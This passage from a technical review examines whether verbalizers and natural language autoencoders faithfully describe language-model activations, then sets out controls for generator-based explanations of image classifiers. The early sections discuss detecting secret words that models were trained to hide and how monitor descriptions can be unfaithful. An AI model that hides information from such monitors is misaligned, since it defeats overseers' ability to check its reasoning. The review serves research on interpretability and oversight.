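In another test, they trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama 3's activations, then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. This worked about as well as LIT on most question types. A verbalizer could therefore score well on these questions by reconstructing the input and answering from that, though the test doesn't prove that verbalizers do this.

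To separate what the two models knew, Li and colleagues invented people and taught the target, but not the verbalizer, six facts about each, including their country and favourite food. In one version, the facts fitted common associations with the person's name. In another, they shuffled the facts among the people, and in a third they made up both the names and the answers.

LIT named the right country 72 percent of the time when the facts fitted the names, but only 3 percent when they were shuffled. Its best result on any of the six shuffled facts was 8 percent. Patchscopes reached 24 and 27 percent on two of them, favourite sport and favourite board game, but Li and colleagues suspect that these were lucky guesses, because Patchscopes produces many answers and counts as correct if any of them is right. Neither method got any made-up fact right. When the target had learned the shuffled facts,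 the verbalizer's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so it seems to have guessed from the names.

Li and colleagues then did the reverse, training the verbalizer but not the target on made-up facts. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, since the target contained none of the answers. LIT scored between 12 and 45 percent on the six facts, and Patchscopes between 24 and 50 percent. This is the same kind of test as explaining an untrained image classifier and finding leopards in the result. The correct answers had to come from the verbalizer, either from its training or by guessing.

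These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Li and colleagues leave open whether larger verbalizers are more faithful.

### Secrets that aren't in the text

Developers of verbalizers have responded with tests in which the text doesn't contain the answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on about a million varied examples, then applied them to models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. Their verbalizer named the word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals, even though it had never received activations from such a specially trained model before. Reconstructing the text can't fully explain this result, because the text didn't contain the word.

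Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, accept that text reconstruction makes verbalizers hard to evaluate. They trained theirs on questions about what the target would write next, choosing ones that are hard to answer from the text so far. This and other changes raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They report that the verbalizers still frequently make things up.

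One of their remedies also relies on repeated sampling, but without using the correct answer. On the secret-word task, 46.6 percent of single answers were right. When Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and accepted one only if at least eight agreed, 94.3 percent of the accepted answers were right, though only 19.4 percent of cases passed. This filters out random errors but can't catch an error that the verbalizer makes every time, such as assigning the same country to the same name.

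### Checking a description by turning it back into numbers

A *natural language autoencoder* resembles a VAE with English text in place of the latent code. A verbalizer $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a short description, and a second model, the reconstructor $R$, turns the description back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the pair to minimize

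$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

This doesn't require anyone to know what the activation means. For Anthropic's Claude models, the descriptions retained enough information to recover 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. But training from scratch was unstable, so the researchers first trained both parts on Claude-written summaries of the input text, which gave the verbalizer a prior about what a description should look like.

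*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested what happens when that prior is wrong. In one experiment, every summary included an added sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Training for reconstruction completely removed this sentence in fewer than 100 steps, probably because a sentence that never changes takes up space without helping to recover the activation.

False statements that varied with the text were much harder to remove. When Claude's summaries were deliberately false, the finished autoencoder recovered 68 percent of the variation, compared with 70 percent for one trained on ordinary summaries. But only 0.7 percent of its claims about the text were plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the one trained on ordinary summaries. It recovered nearly as much variation possibly because even the false summaries usually quoted the text's last word correctly, which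 may be enough to recover much of the activation. The experiment used a small model. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 is considerably more accurate, and about 64 percent of its claims about a text's theme were judged plausible.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee a true description. Suppose the verbalizer writes "dog" wherever it used to write "cat" and the reverse, and the reconstructor swaps the words back before reading. If $\sigma$ is the swap, then

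$$R\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(V(h)))\big) = R(V(h))$$

The reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but a person reading the description will think of the wrong animal. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue similarly in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. The training penalty that ties StylEx's GAN to a classifier has a related weakness, because different features can produce matching outputs.

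Denamganaï also measured how useful the descriptions are to a reader. The reader, another language model, had to pick a true statement about a conversation from a set that also contained up to eight false versions, each with one or two details changed. Some sets gave away the answer by their wording alone, so Denamganaï repeated the test with a description from a different conversation and used that score as the floor. The gain is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score:

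$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

Descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, which is 12 percent of the possible gain over the floor. For Gemma-3-12B, the figure was about 25 percent. A reader given the conversation itself instead of a description achieved 92 to 100 percent of the possible gain. The descriptions did much better when the false statements came from other conversations, so they conveyed the general subject but few details.

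The verbalizer may not cause all of the loss. A *linear probe*, a simple model trained to read information directly from the activation, also gained only 17 percent, and only 5 percent when Denamganaï reworded the true statement. Each test used a single activation from near the end of the conversation, and that activation may not contain every detail in an easily readable form.

In another of Denamganaï's experiments, Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, pointing to one option. The conversation doesn't reveal whether the hint changed the answer, so a separate run without the hint was used to check. A linear probe could detect the hint's effect from the activation, which shows that the information was available. But the verbalizer's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers gained at most 8 percent from them.

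### Evidence that the descriptions reflect the target

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for their themes rather than trusting individual claims, and they check important findings by other means. In one experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number and told it that even numbers would earn a reward. It usually gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. After this change, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

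Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief behind the choice. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added numbers carry the content of the edit, so the model may just be responding as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. The experiment shows that the edited content can affect the model, but not that the original description was complete or correctly identified the model's state.

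Other work tries to cancel out the influence of the text a model reads. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) takes a model trained to hide a secret word and the original version of that model, subtracts one model's activations from the other's, and describes the difference. This recovers the secret word for most of the models tested. If both models read the same text, the subtraction should remove much of what the text alone contributes.

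*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a text-only comparison in its tests. One test is to identify the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. To check that the target model doesn't just state the answer when asked, the researchers also give it the essay and ask directly, using 32 different wordings.

### Where the comparison with image classifiers stops

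Several of these controls carry over to image classifiers. Shuffled brain scans and facts stored only in the verbalizer correspond to a null classifier. The floor in BrainBits corresponds to running the generator without the classifier's signal. Comparing a model before and after special training resembles comparing classifiers with and without a planted flaw.

The warning about picking the best of several images also applies to some counterfactual methods, which retry until the classifier's answer flips. In the DiME experiment without guidance from the classifier's gradient, 8.6 percent of the edits flipped the answer. If attempts were independent, five of them would produce at least one flip 36 percent of the time.

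The ceiling is harder to apply to counterfactuals because, unlike reconstructions, they have no true picture to be compared with. Many different edits to a portrait can flip a classifier's answer, and no photograph shows which edit is right. A planted flaw comes closest, because the researcher then knows which feature should change, though not exactly what the edited picture should look like.

Reconstructions of what someone imagines fall in between. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, point out that nobody else can observe an imagined picture, so researchers must score a reconstruction against a stand-in. In every study they reviewed that scored the images themselves, the stand-in was a picture the person had seen before and was recalling. They propose a measure of "neural dependence" that combines tests using uninformative brain data. It would be near zero if the generator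 could have scored as well without the real signal. The comparisons stay within a category, presumably so that recognizing "dog" doesn't count as recovering a particular dog. They haven't yet validated the measure on independent data. They also propose a checklist of ten things to report, and none of the ten studies they examined reported all of them in a form a reader could fully check.

A classifier is also much easier to test than a brain. If a researcher suspects that the generator added a beard that doesn't affect the classification, they can remove the beard and run the classifier again. They would have to put a person back in the scanner to find out whether that person's brain responds to a detail in a reconstructed picture.

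## Which controls separate the classifier's contribution from the generator's?

Suppose an investigator uses a diffusion model to explain a classifier that sorts portraits into "old" and "young". When the diffusion model edits portraits from "old" to "young", it often removes the person's glasses. The classifier may rely on glasses, or the generator may have learned that younger people wear them less often. A series of controls, starting with the easiest to run, can help distinguish these explanations, though no single control is conclusive.

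### Keep only the edits that flip the answer

The easiest control is to run the classifier on every finished picture and discard those it doesn't put in the target class. A picture that the classifier still labels "old" can't show what would have changed the label to "young".

This check has to come after the last processing step. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, point out that the last stage of ACE redraws parts of the picture without guidance from the classifier, so the classifier's answer could change again. With more than two classes, the picture also has to reach the target class, not just leave the original one. About 55 percent of the edits that Väth and colleagues made for SimCLR ended up in a third class.

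If the generator takes the glasses off everyone it makes younger, though, they will also be missing from the pictures that pass.

### Randomizing the classifier

A null classifier can show which changes appear even though nothing in the classifier should cause them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two such tests for saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a prediction.

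One test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The other shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network until it has memorized more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. If the new network's maps resemble those of a network trained on the true labels, they can't explain what that network learned about the classes.

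Some popular methods failed the test of replacing the classifier's trained weights with random ones. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it traces an output back to the pixels, produced almost the same map with either set of weights. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that highlights outlines and involves no classifier. Plain gradients passed the test because their maps changed when the weights were randomized.

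Another method multiplies the gradient by the picture. In a photograph of a small bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several groups of layers were given random weights, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the picture dominates the product, so the result looks meaningful even when the gradient is random. Generators pose the same risk because they supply recognizable content whatever the gradient is.

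*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) objects that a network with random upper layers keeps much of its original behaviour because its lower layers are still trained. If the lower layers don't respond to the still surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should mark the lake as irrelevant both before and after the upper layers are randomized.

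Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two groups with the same number of inputs, but the inputs in one group are ten times as strong. When the strong group raises the unit's total, the weak group raises it more only about 3 percent of the time.

Some architectures, such as ResNet-34, preserve even more because they have connections that carry activations around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single late layer of ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful explanation of that network should hardly change, yet the lack of change would count against the explanation in this test.

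Binder and colleagues also object that noisy maps score well on the test. A method scores higher the less its maps from before and after the weights are randomized resemble each other, and two maps of pure noise hardly resemble each other at all. They still accept randomization as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the explanation, but not as a way to rank the methods that pass.

Both objections also apply to counterfactual images. Before using a partly randomized network as a null baseline, researchers should check that its predictions no longer follow the original classifier's. They should also use the same starting noise for both classifiers, since the noise affects the image too.

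### Training a better-matched null

An untrained network is a weak control for counterfactuals, even when every layer is random. Väth and colleagues tested one, and none of the 300 edits changed its prediction, so discarding the failed edits would leave nothing to compare.

Keeping the failures wouldn't solve the problem. In the earlier portrait example, a classifier that uses only hair colour pushes the portrait by $(2, 0)$, and the generator's correlations turn this into a change of $(2, 1.6)$, where the second number is the change in the beard. An untrained network's gradient resembles random speckle and pushes neither feature in a consistent direction, so the average beard change is 0. Comparing 1.6 with this 0 would wrongly suggest that the classifier uses beards.

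Now suppose the null has learned hair colour from portraits in which beards are equally common among people with dark and light hair. It also pushes by $(2, 0)$, and the beard again grows by 1.6. The difference in beard growth between the classifiers is 0, which is correct. A good null should do the same task as the classifier under study, but be trained on data in which the suspected feature doesn't help predict the label. A network trained on shuffled labels isn't a good match either, because it has memorized labels unrelated to hair. Untrained networks are still useful for showing what a helper model adds by itself.

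For the glasses, the investigator could train a second age classifier on portraits in which old and young people wear glasses equally often. It should otherwise be as similar to the first as possible, with the same architecture, amount of training data and accuracy.

Experiments by Weng and colleagues show what such a null can reveal. For each of four tasks, they trained classifiers on three datasets in which 100, 75 or 50 percent of the positive examples contained an unrelated feature, such as a pacemaker in X-rays that show an enlarged heart. The 50 percent dataset was fully balanced. They then used FastDiME, guided by a separate network that recognizes the feature, to add or remove it in test pictures. The table gives the average size of the change in the classifier's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1:

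| Task | Added or removed feature | Trained at 100% | Trained at 75% | Trained at 50% (balanced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Weng and colleagues take the increase with stronger bias as evidence that their test works. The last column can also serve as a baseline. The balanced heart classifier had little reason to rely on pacemakers, but its confidence still changed by 0.12, perhaps because the generator altered other parts of the X-ray. An investigator who measured a change of 0.15 without a balanced classifier for comparison might attribute the whole change to the pacemaker.

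The direction of the change can be more informative than its size. Accidental changes to the rest of an X-ray should often cancel in a signed average, whereas reliance on pacemakers should shift the confidence in one direction. Removing a pacemaker changed the confidence by a signed average of 0.14 for the 75 percent classifier and −0.01 for the balanced one. Accidental changes don't always cancel, however, since removing a smile still shifted the balanced age classifier by 0.09.

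The main drawback of this null is that someone has to suspect that glasses matter, then label them in the training data and balance them. The null is also a different network from the classifier under study, and the two could differ in other ways that affect the edits. Training several nulls from different starting weights shows how much of the difference is due to chance.

### Running the generator without the classifier

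The investigator can also leave out the classifier. The simplest way, which corresponds to the floor in BrainBits, is to denoise each portrait without guidance and count how often the glasses vanish. But unguided denoising doesn't steer the portrait toward a younger face, so it may keep glasses that the generator would remove if the face were younger.

A stronger baseline has the generator change the class using what it has learned about the two groups. He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, do this with brain scans. They start from StyleGAN2's code $w$ for a scan and train a network to split it into two parts:

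$$w \approx c + s$$

The common part $c$ should contain the anatomy that healthy and diseased brains share, and the salient part $s$ should contain the tumour. One network is trained to identify the scan's group from $c$, and another is trained to predict $s$ from $c$. The splitting network is trained to make both fail. To add a tumour to a healthy scan, the method keeps that scan's $c$ and takes $s$ from a patient with a tumour.

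No classifier guides these edits. He and Gori afterwards ran a separately trained tumour classifier on the results and on edits from methods that follow a classifier's gradient:

| Method | Answers flipped by adding a tumour | Answers flipped by removing a tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive analysis, no classifier | 95.3% | 91.4% |
| ACE | 97.7% | 89.5% |
| DiME | 94.7% | 74.1% |
| FastDiME | 90.5% | 69.6% |

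A reasonably accurate tumour classifier will respond to a realistic tumour regardless of why the generator added it, so the generator can achieve a high flip rate without any information from the classifier.

He and Gori offer their method as a replacement for classifier-guided explanations, partly because guidance can introduce the classifier's biases into the explanation. An auditor wants to find those biases, so removing the guidance is a serious drawback for an audit. The method would make the same edits for every tumour classifier, so it can't reveal a fault in any particular one. It is more useful as a baseline, because if a guided method shows only what the baseline shows, its pictures add no evidence about the classifier under study.

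A feature that appears in the baseline may still matter to the classifier. If all the tumour scans came from one hospital, $s$ would probably include that hospital's typical brightness as well as the tumour. The classifier could have learned to rely on that brightness from the same scans, so finding brightness changes in both sets of edits would not show whether it did.

### Swapping the generator

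Changing the generator while keeping the classifier the same shows which parts of an explanation depend on the generator. If the glasses vanish with one generator but stay with another, the pictures alone aren't enough to show that the classifier relies on glasses. Agreement between generators is less informative, because they can share a bias. For example, the gaps in two versions of Stable Diffusion were strongly correlated.

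*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains classifiers of time series, such as the electrical signal of a heartbeat. It divides the signal into regions and assigns each one credit with a variant of Shapley values. When GRAIL treats a region as unknown, a generator draws a replacement. The default generator is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here draws smooth curves to fit the signal on either side. The paper also tries a VAE and a diffusion model.

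To measure faithfulness, they removed regions and calculated how well the credit for each region matched the change in the classifier's output. They removed regions in two ways, by generating a realistic replacement (on-manifold) and by splicing in material that needn't fit (off-manifold). These are the results for artificial signals, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Generator used in the explanation | On-manifold faithfulness | Off-manifold faithfulness |
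|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.662 | −0.092 |
| VAE | 0.610 | 0.335 |
| Diffusion model | 0.430 | 0.439 |

The generator that scores best on one measure scores worst on the other. Menadjiev and colleagues warn that a more powerful generator can raise measured faithfulness while making the underlying comparison less clear, because its replacements become more like those made by splicing. In these results, only the off-manifold score rose. The diffusion model's low on-manifold score is uncertain because they ran that model with 16 random orderings of the regions instead of 128.

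The same problem affects comparisons between explanation methods, because a method tends to do well when the test removes evidence the same way the method does. In the main experiment on artificial signals, GRAIL had the highest on-manifold score (0.872) but a negative off-manifold score (−0.184), while most of its competitors showed the opposite pattern.

A good faithfulness score doesn't show that the generator is accurate, either. Menadjiev and colleagues checked whether real regions fell within the range predicted by the Gaussian process as often as they should. They found substantial errors even for heartbeats, where its explanations scored well. The generator therefore needs its own test. In the glasses example, the investigator could first check whether the generator can reproduce portraits with various kinds of frames.

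### Weakening the prior and removing the helpers

Instead of replacing the generator, the investigator can change how strongly it affects the result. Return to the two portrait classifiers that led to the same picture, one that uses only hair and one that also uses the beard. The table shows how much beard the search adds for each at different prior strengths $L$:

| Prior strength $L$ | Classifier that uses only hair | Classifier that uses hair and beard |
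|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 1.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.20 |

At $L = 1$, both portraits gain a much fuller beard. As the prior gets weaker, the beard nearly disappears for the first classifier but levels off near 1.18 for the second. This trend can be used to distinguish two classifiers that are hard to tell apart at a single setting.

Real methods have no single setting for $L$. According to Weng and colleagues, DiME follows a weighted sum of three gradients:

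$$\lambda_c \nabla L_c + \lambda_1 \nabla L_1 + \lambda_p \nabla L_{\text{perc}}$$

The terms represent the classifier and the pixel and perceptual differences from the original. The initial amount of noise also matters. It makes sense to vary these settings one at a time and plot how often the glasses disappear.

With photographs, the prior can only be weakened so far before the search produces mostly adversarial noise. Even if the classifier uses glasses, a little speckle may flip its answer before the search changes them, so a downward trend doesn't prove that the classifier ignores glasses.

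The investigator should also test the helper models by removing the robust classifier, the surrogate, the mask and the perceptual loss one at a time, for both the classifier under study and the null. If a change disappears for both when a helper is removed, it probably came from that helper, as the leopards did in the experiment by Väth and colleagues.

Removing a helper can also break the search, so that few edits succeed. In that case, substituting a similar helper trained on different data is more informative. Weng and colleagues suggest using an adversarially robust classifier mainly to make images, not to explain classifiers, because an explanation method should work for any classifier, robust or not.

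### Planting a flaw

The controls so far test for changes that the classifier didn't cause. A planted flaw tests whether the procedure can detect a real dependence. The investigator could train a third age classifier on portraits in which nearly all the old people and none of the young people wear glasses, and should then check its answers directly to confirm that it uses the glasses. If the glasses disappear no more often than they do for the null, the procedure can't detect this dependence, and a negative result for the original classifier is little evidence that it doesn't use glasses.

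Planting flaws of different strengths shows how strong a flaw must be before the procedure detects it. In Weng and colleagues' skin lesion experiments, the average absolute change was 0.19 for the most strongly biased classifier, 0.10 for the moderately biased one and 0.09 for the balanced one, so this measure could easily miss a moderate dependence on ruler marks. The signed change was more sensitive, averaging −0.09 for the moderately biased classifier and −0.03 for the balanced one when FastDiME added ruler marks.

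Glasses are large, common and easy to draw, so a successful test with them doesn't guarantee that the procedure can find subtler flaws.

### The glasses, with numbers

In this example with invented numbers, the investigator edits each of 200 portraits of people with glasses from "old" to "young" twice, once for the classifier under study and once for the balanced null. Both edits use the same generator, settings and starting noise, and every edit flips the answer. Glasses disappear in 62 of the 200 edits for the classifier under study (31 percent) and 54 of the 200 for the null (27 percent).

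The difference is 4 percentage points. If we treat the two sets of edits as independent samples, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.31 \times 0.69}{200} + \frac{0.27 \times 0.73}{200}} \approx 0.045$$

An approximate 95 percent interval, 1.96 standard errors to either side, runs from −5 to 13 points. It includes 0, so these edits don't show that the classifier relies on glasses. Without the null, the investigator would have seen only that glasses vanished from almost a third of the portraits, and might have reported a bias.

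The result doesn't rule out an effect of the classifier, because a difference of 13 points would also fit the data. The investigator would need about 2,000 edits for each classifier to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points this way.

A paired test is better because both sets of edits start from the same portraits. The generator may tend to erase thin wire frames and keep thick ones, whichever classifier guides it. Treating the samples as independent counts this variation between portraits as uncertainty about the classifiers. A paired test compares the two edits of each portrait and uses only the portraits where the outcomes differ. If the glasses vanish only for the classifier under study in $b$ portraits and only for the null in $c$, then with $n$ portraits

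$$\text{difference} = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The same totals of 62 and 54 could come from very different pairs:

| Vanish for both | Only for the classifier under study | Only for the null | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 10 | 2 | 1 to 7 points |
| 20 | 42 | 34 | −5 to 13 points |

In the first case, there is some evidence that the classifier affects the glasses. If it made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4 percent of the time. In the second case, pairing hardly helps. The investigator can't tell from the totals which case applies, and so has to record the outcome for each portrait. If some edits fail to flip the classifier's decision, the comparison should include only the portraits for which the decision flipped with both classifiers.

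Even in the first case, 52 of the 62 pairs of glasses that vanished also vanished for the null, so a single portrait without its glasses would be poor evidence of a bias. The interval covers only the variation between portraits, and a null trained from different starting weights might have given a different total. An investigator who checks 40 attributes should also expect about two to differ at the 5 percent level by chance. Menadjiev and colleagues adjust for this across their 144 comparisons.

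### Testing the feature directly

The next step is to test the classifier on real photographs, so that no generator can affect the result. The investigator could photograph people with and without their glasses, in the same pose and light, and measure the average change in the classifier's score for "old". If the score falls consistently when the glasses come off, and the null's score doesn't, the classifier relies on glasses in photographs like these.

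Comparing existing photographs of people with and without glasses would be easier but less convincing, because the groups may differ in other ways. Weng and colleagues give the example of X-rays in which pacemakers often appear with text markers. A classifier could perform differently on X-rays with pacemakers because it responds to the text.

For some features, no such pair of photographs can exist. For example, nobody can enlarge the cell nuclei in a slice of tissue and leave the rest unchanged. *CPathOGen* (Singhal and Rai, 2026) uses a generator for tests like this, with several safeguards. Its diffusion model generates images of stained tissue from a map of the cells and a list of measurements, such as the size of the nuclei and the colour of the stain. To test one feature, Singhal and Rai change its value, keep the others fixed and reuse the same starting noise.

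They also check that the picture shows the requested change. The generator makes eight candidates for each cell map, and a cell-detection program selects the one that best matches the map. The selection doesn't use the output of the classifier under study, so it can't favour pictures that produce a particular answer. Two other cell-detection programs then measure the results independently.

Singhal and Rai test one change that requires no generator, rotating the image by quarter turns. In three classifiers of breast cancer subtypes, enlarging or shrinking the nuclei changed 32 to 36 percent of the predictions, while rotation alone changed 15 to 29 percent. The orientation of a tissue slice shouldn't affect the diagnosis, so part of the response to the nuclei may reflect general instability in the classifiers. Singhal and Rai acknowledge that properties they don't control may also change.

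Edits to existing photographs need a similar check. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), which tests vision-language models, uses a segmentation program to outline the object that should change. It requires enough change inside the outline and little outside it. This would catch a generator that redrew the hair while removing the glasses, but not one that smoothed the skin around the eyes. People rating the edited pictures could notice the smoothing.

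### What a paper should report

Väth and colleagues recommend four measurements for counterfactual images: how often the classifier under study gives the target answer, how often other classifiers do, the perceptual distance from the original, and FID. None of them measures how much of a change came from the generator. A paper that draws conclusions about a classifier from generated images should also report:

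- the training data of the generator and every helper model, and whether either used class labels
- the prior settings, the starting noise, and the number of edits attempted, retried and discarded
- how the authors chose the examples they show
- how often each feature of interest changed for the classifier under study, for a trained null and with no classifier, with paired counts and an interval
- what happened with another generator, with other prior strengths and without each helper
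- the weakest planted flaw that the procedure detected
- the result of a direct test on real images, or the reason why none was possible
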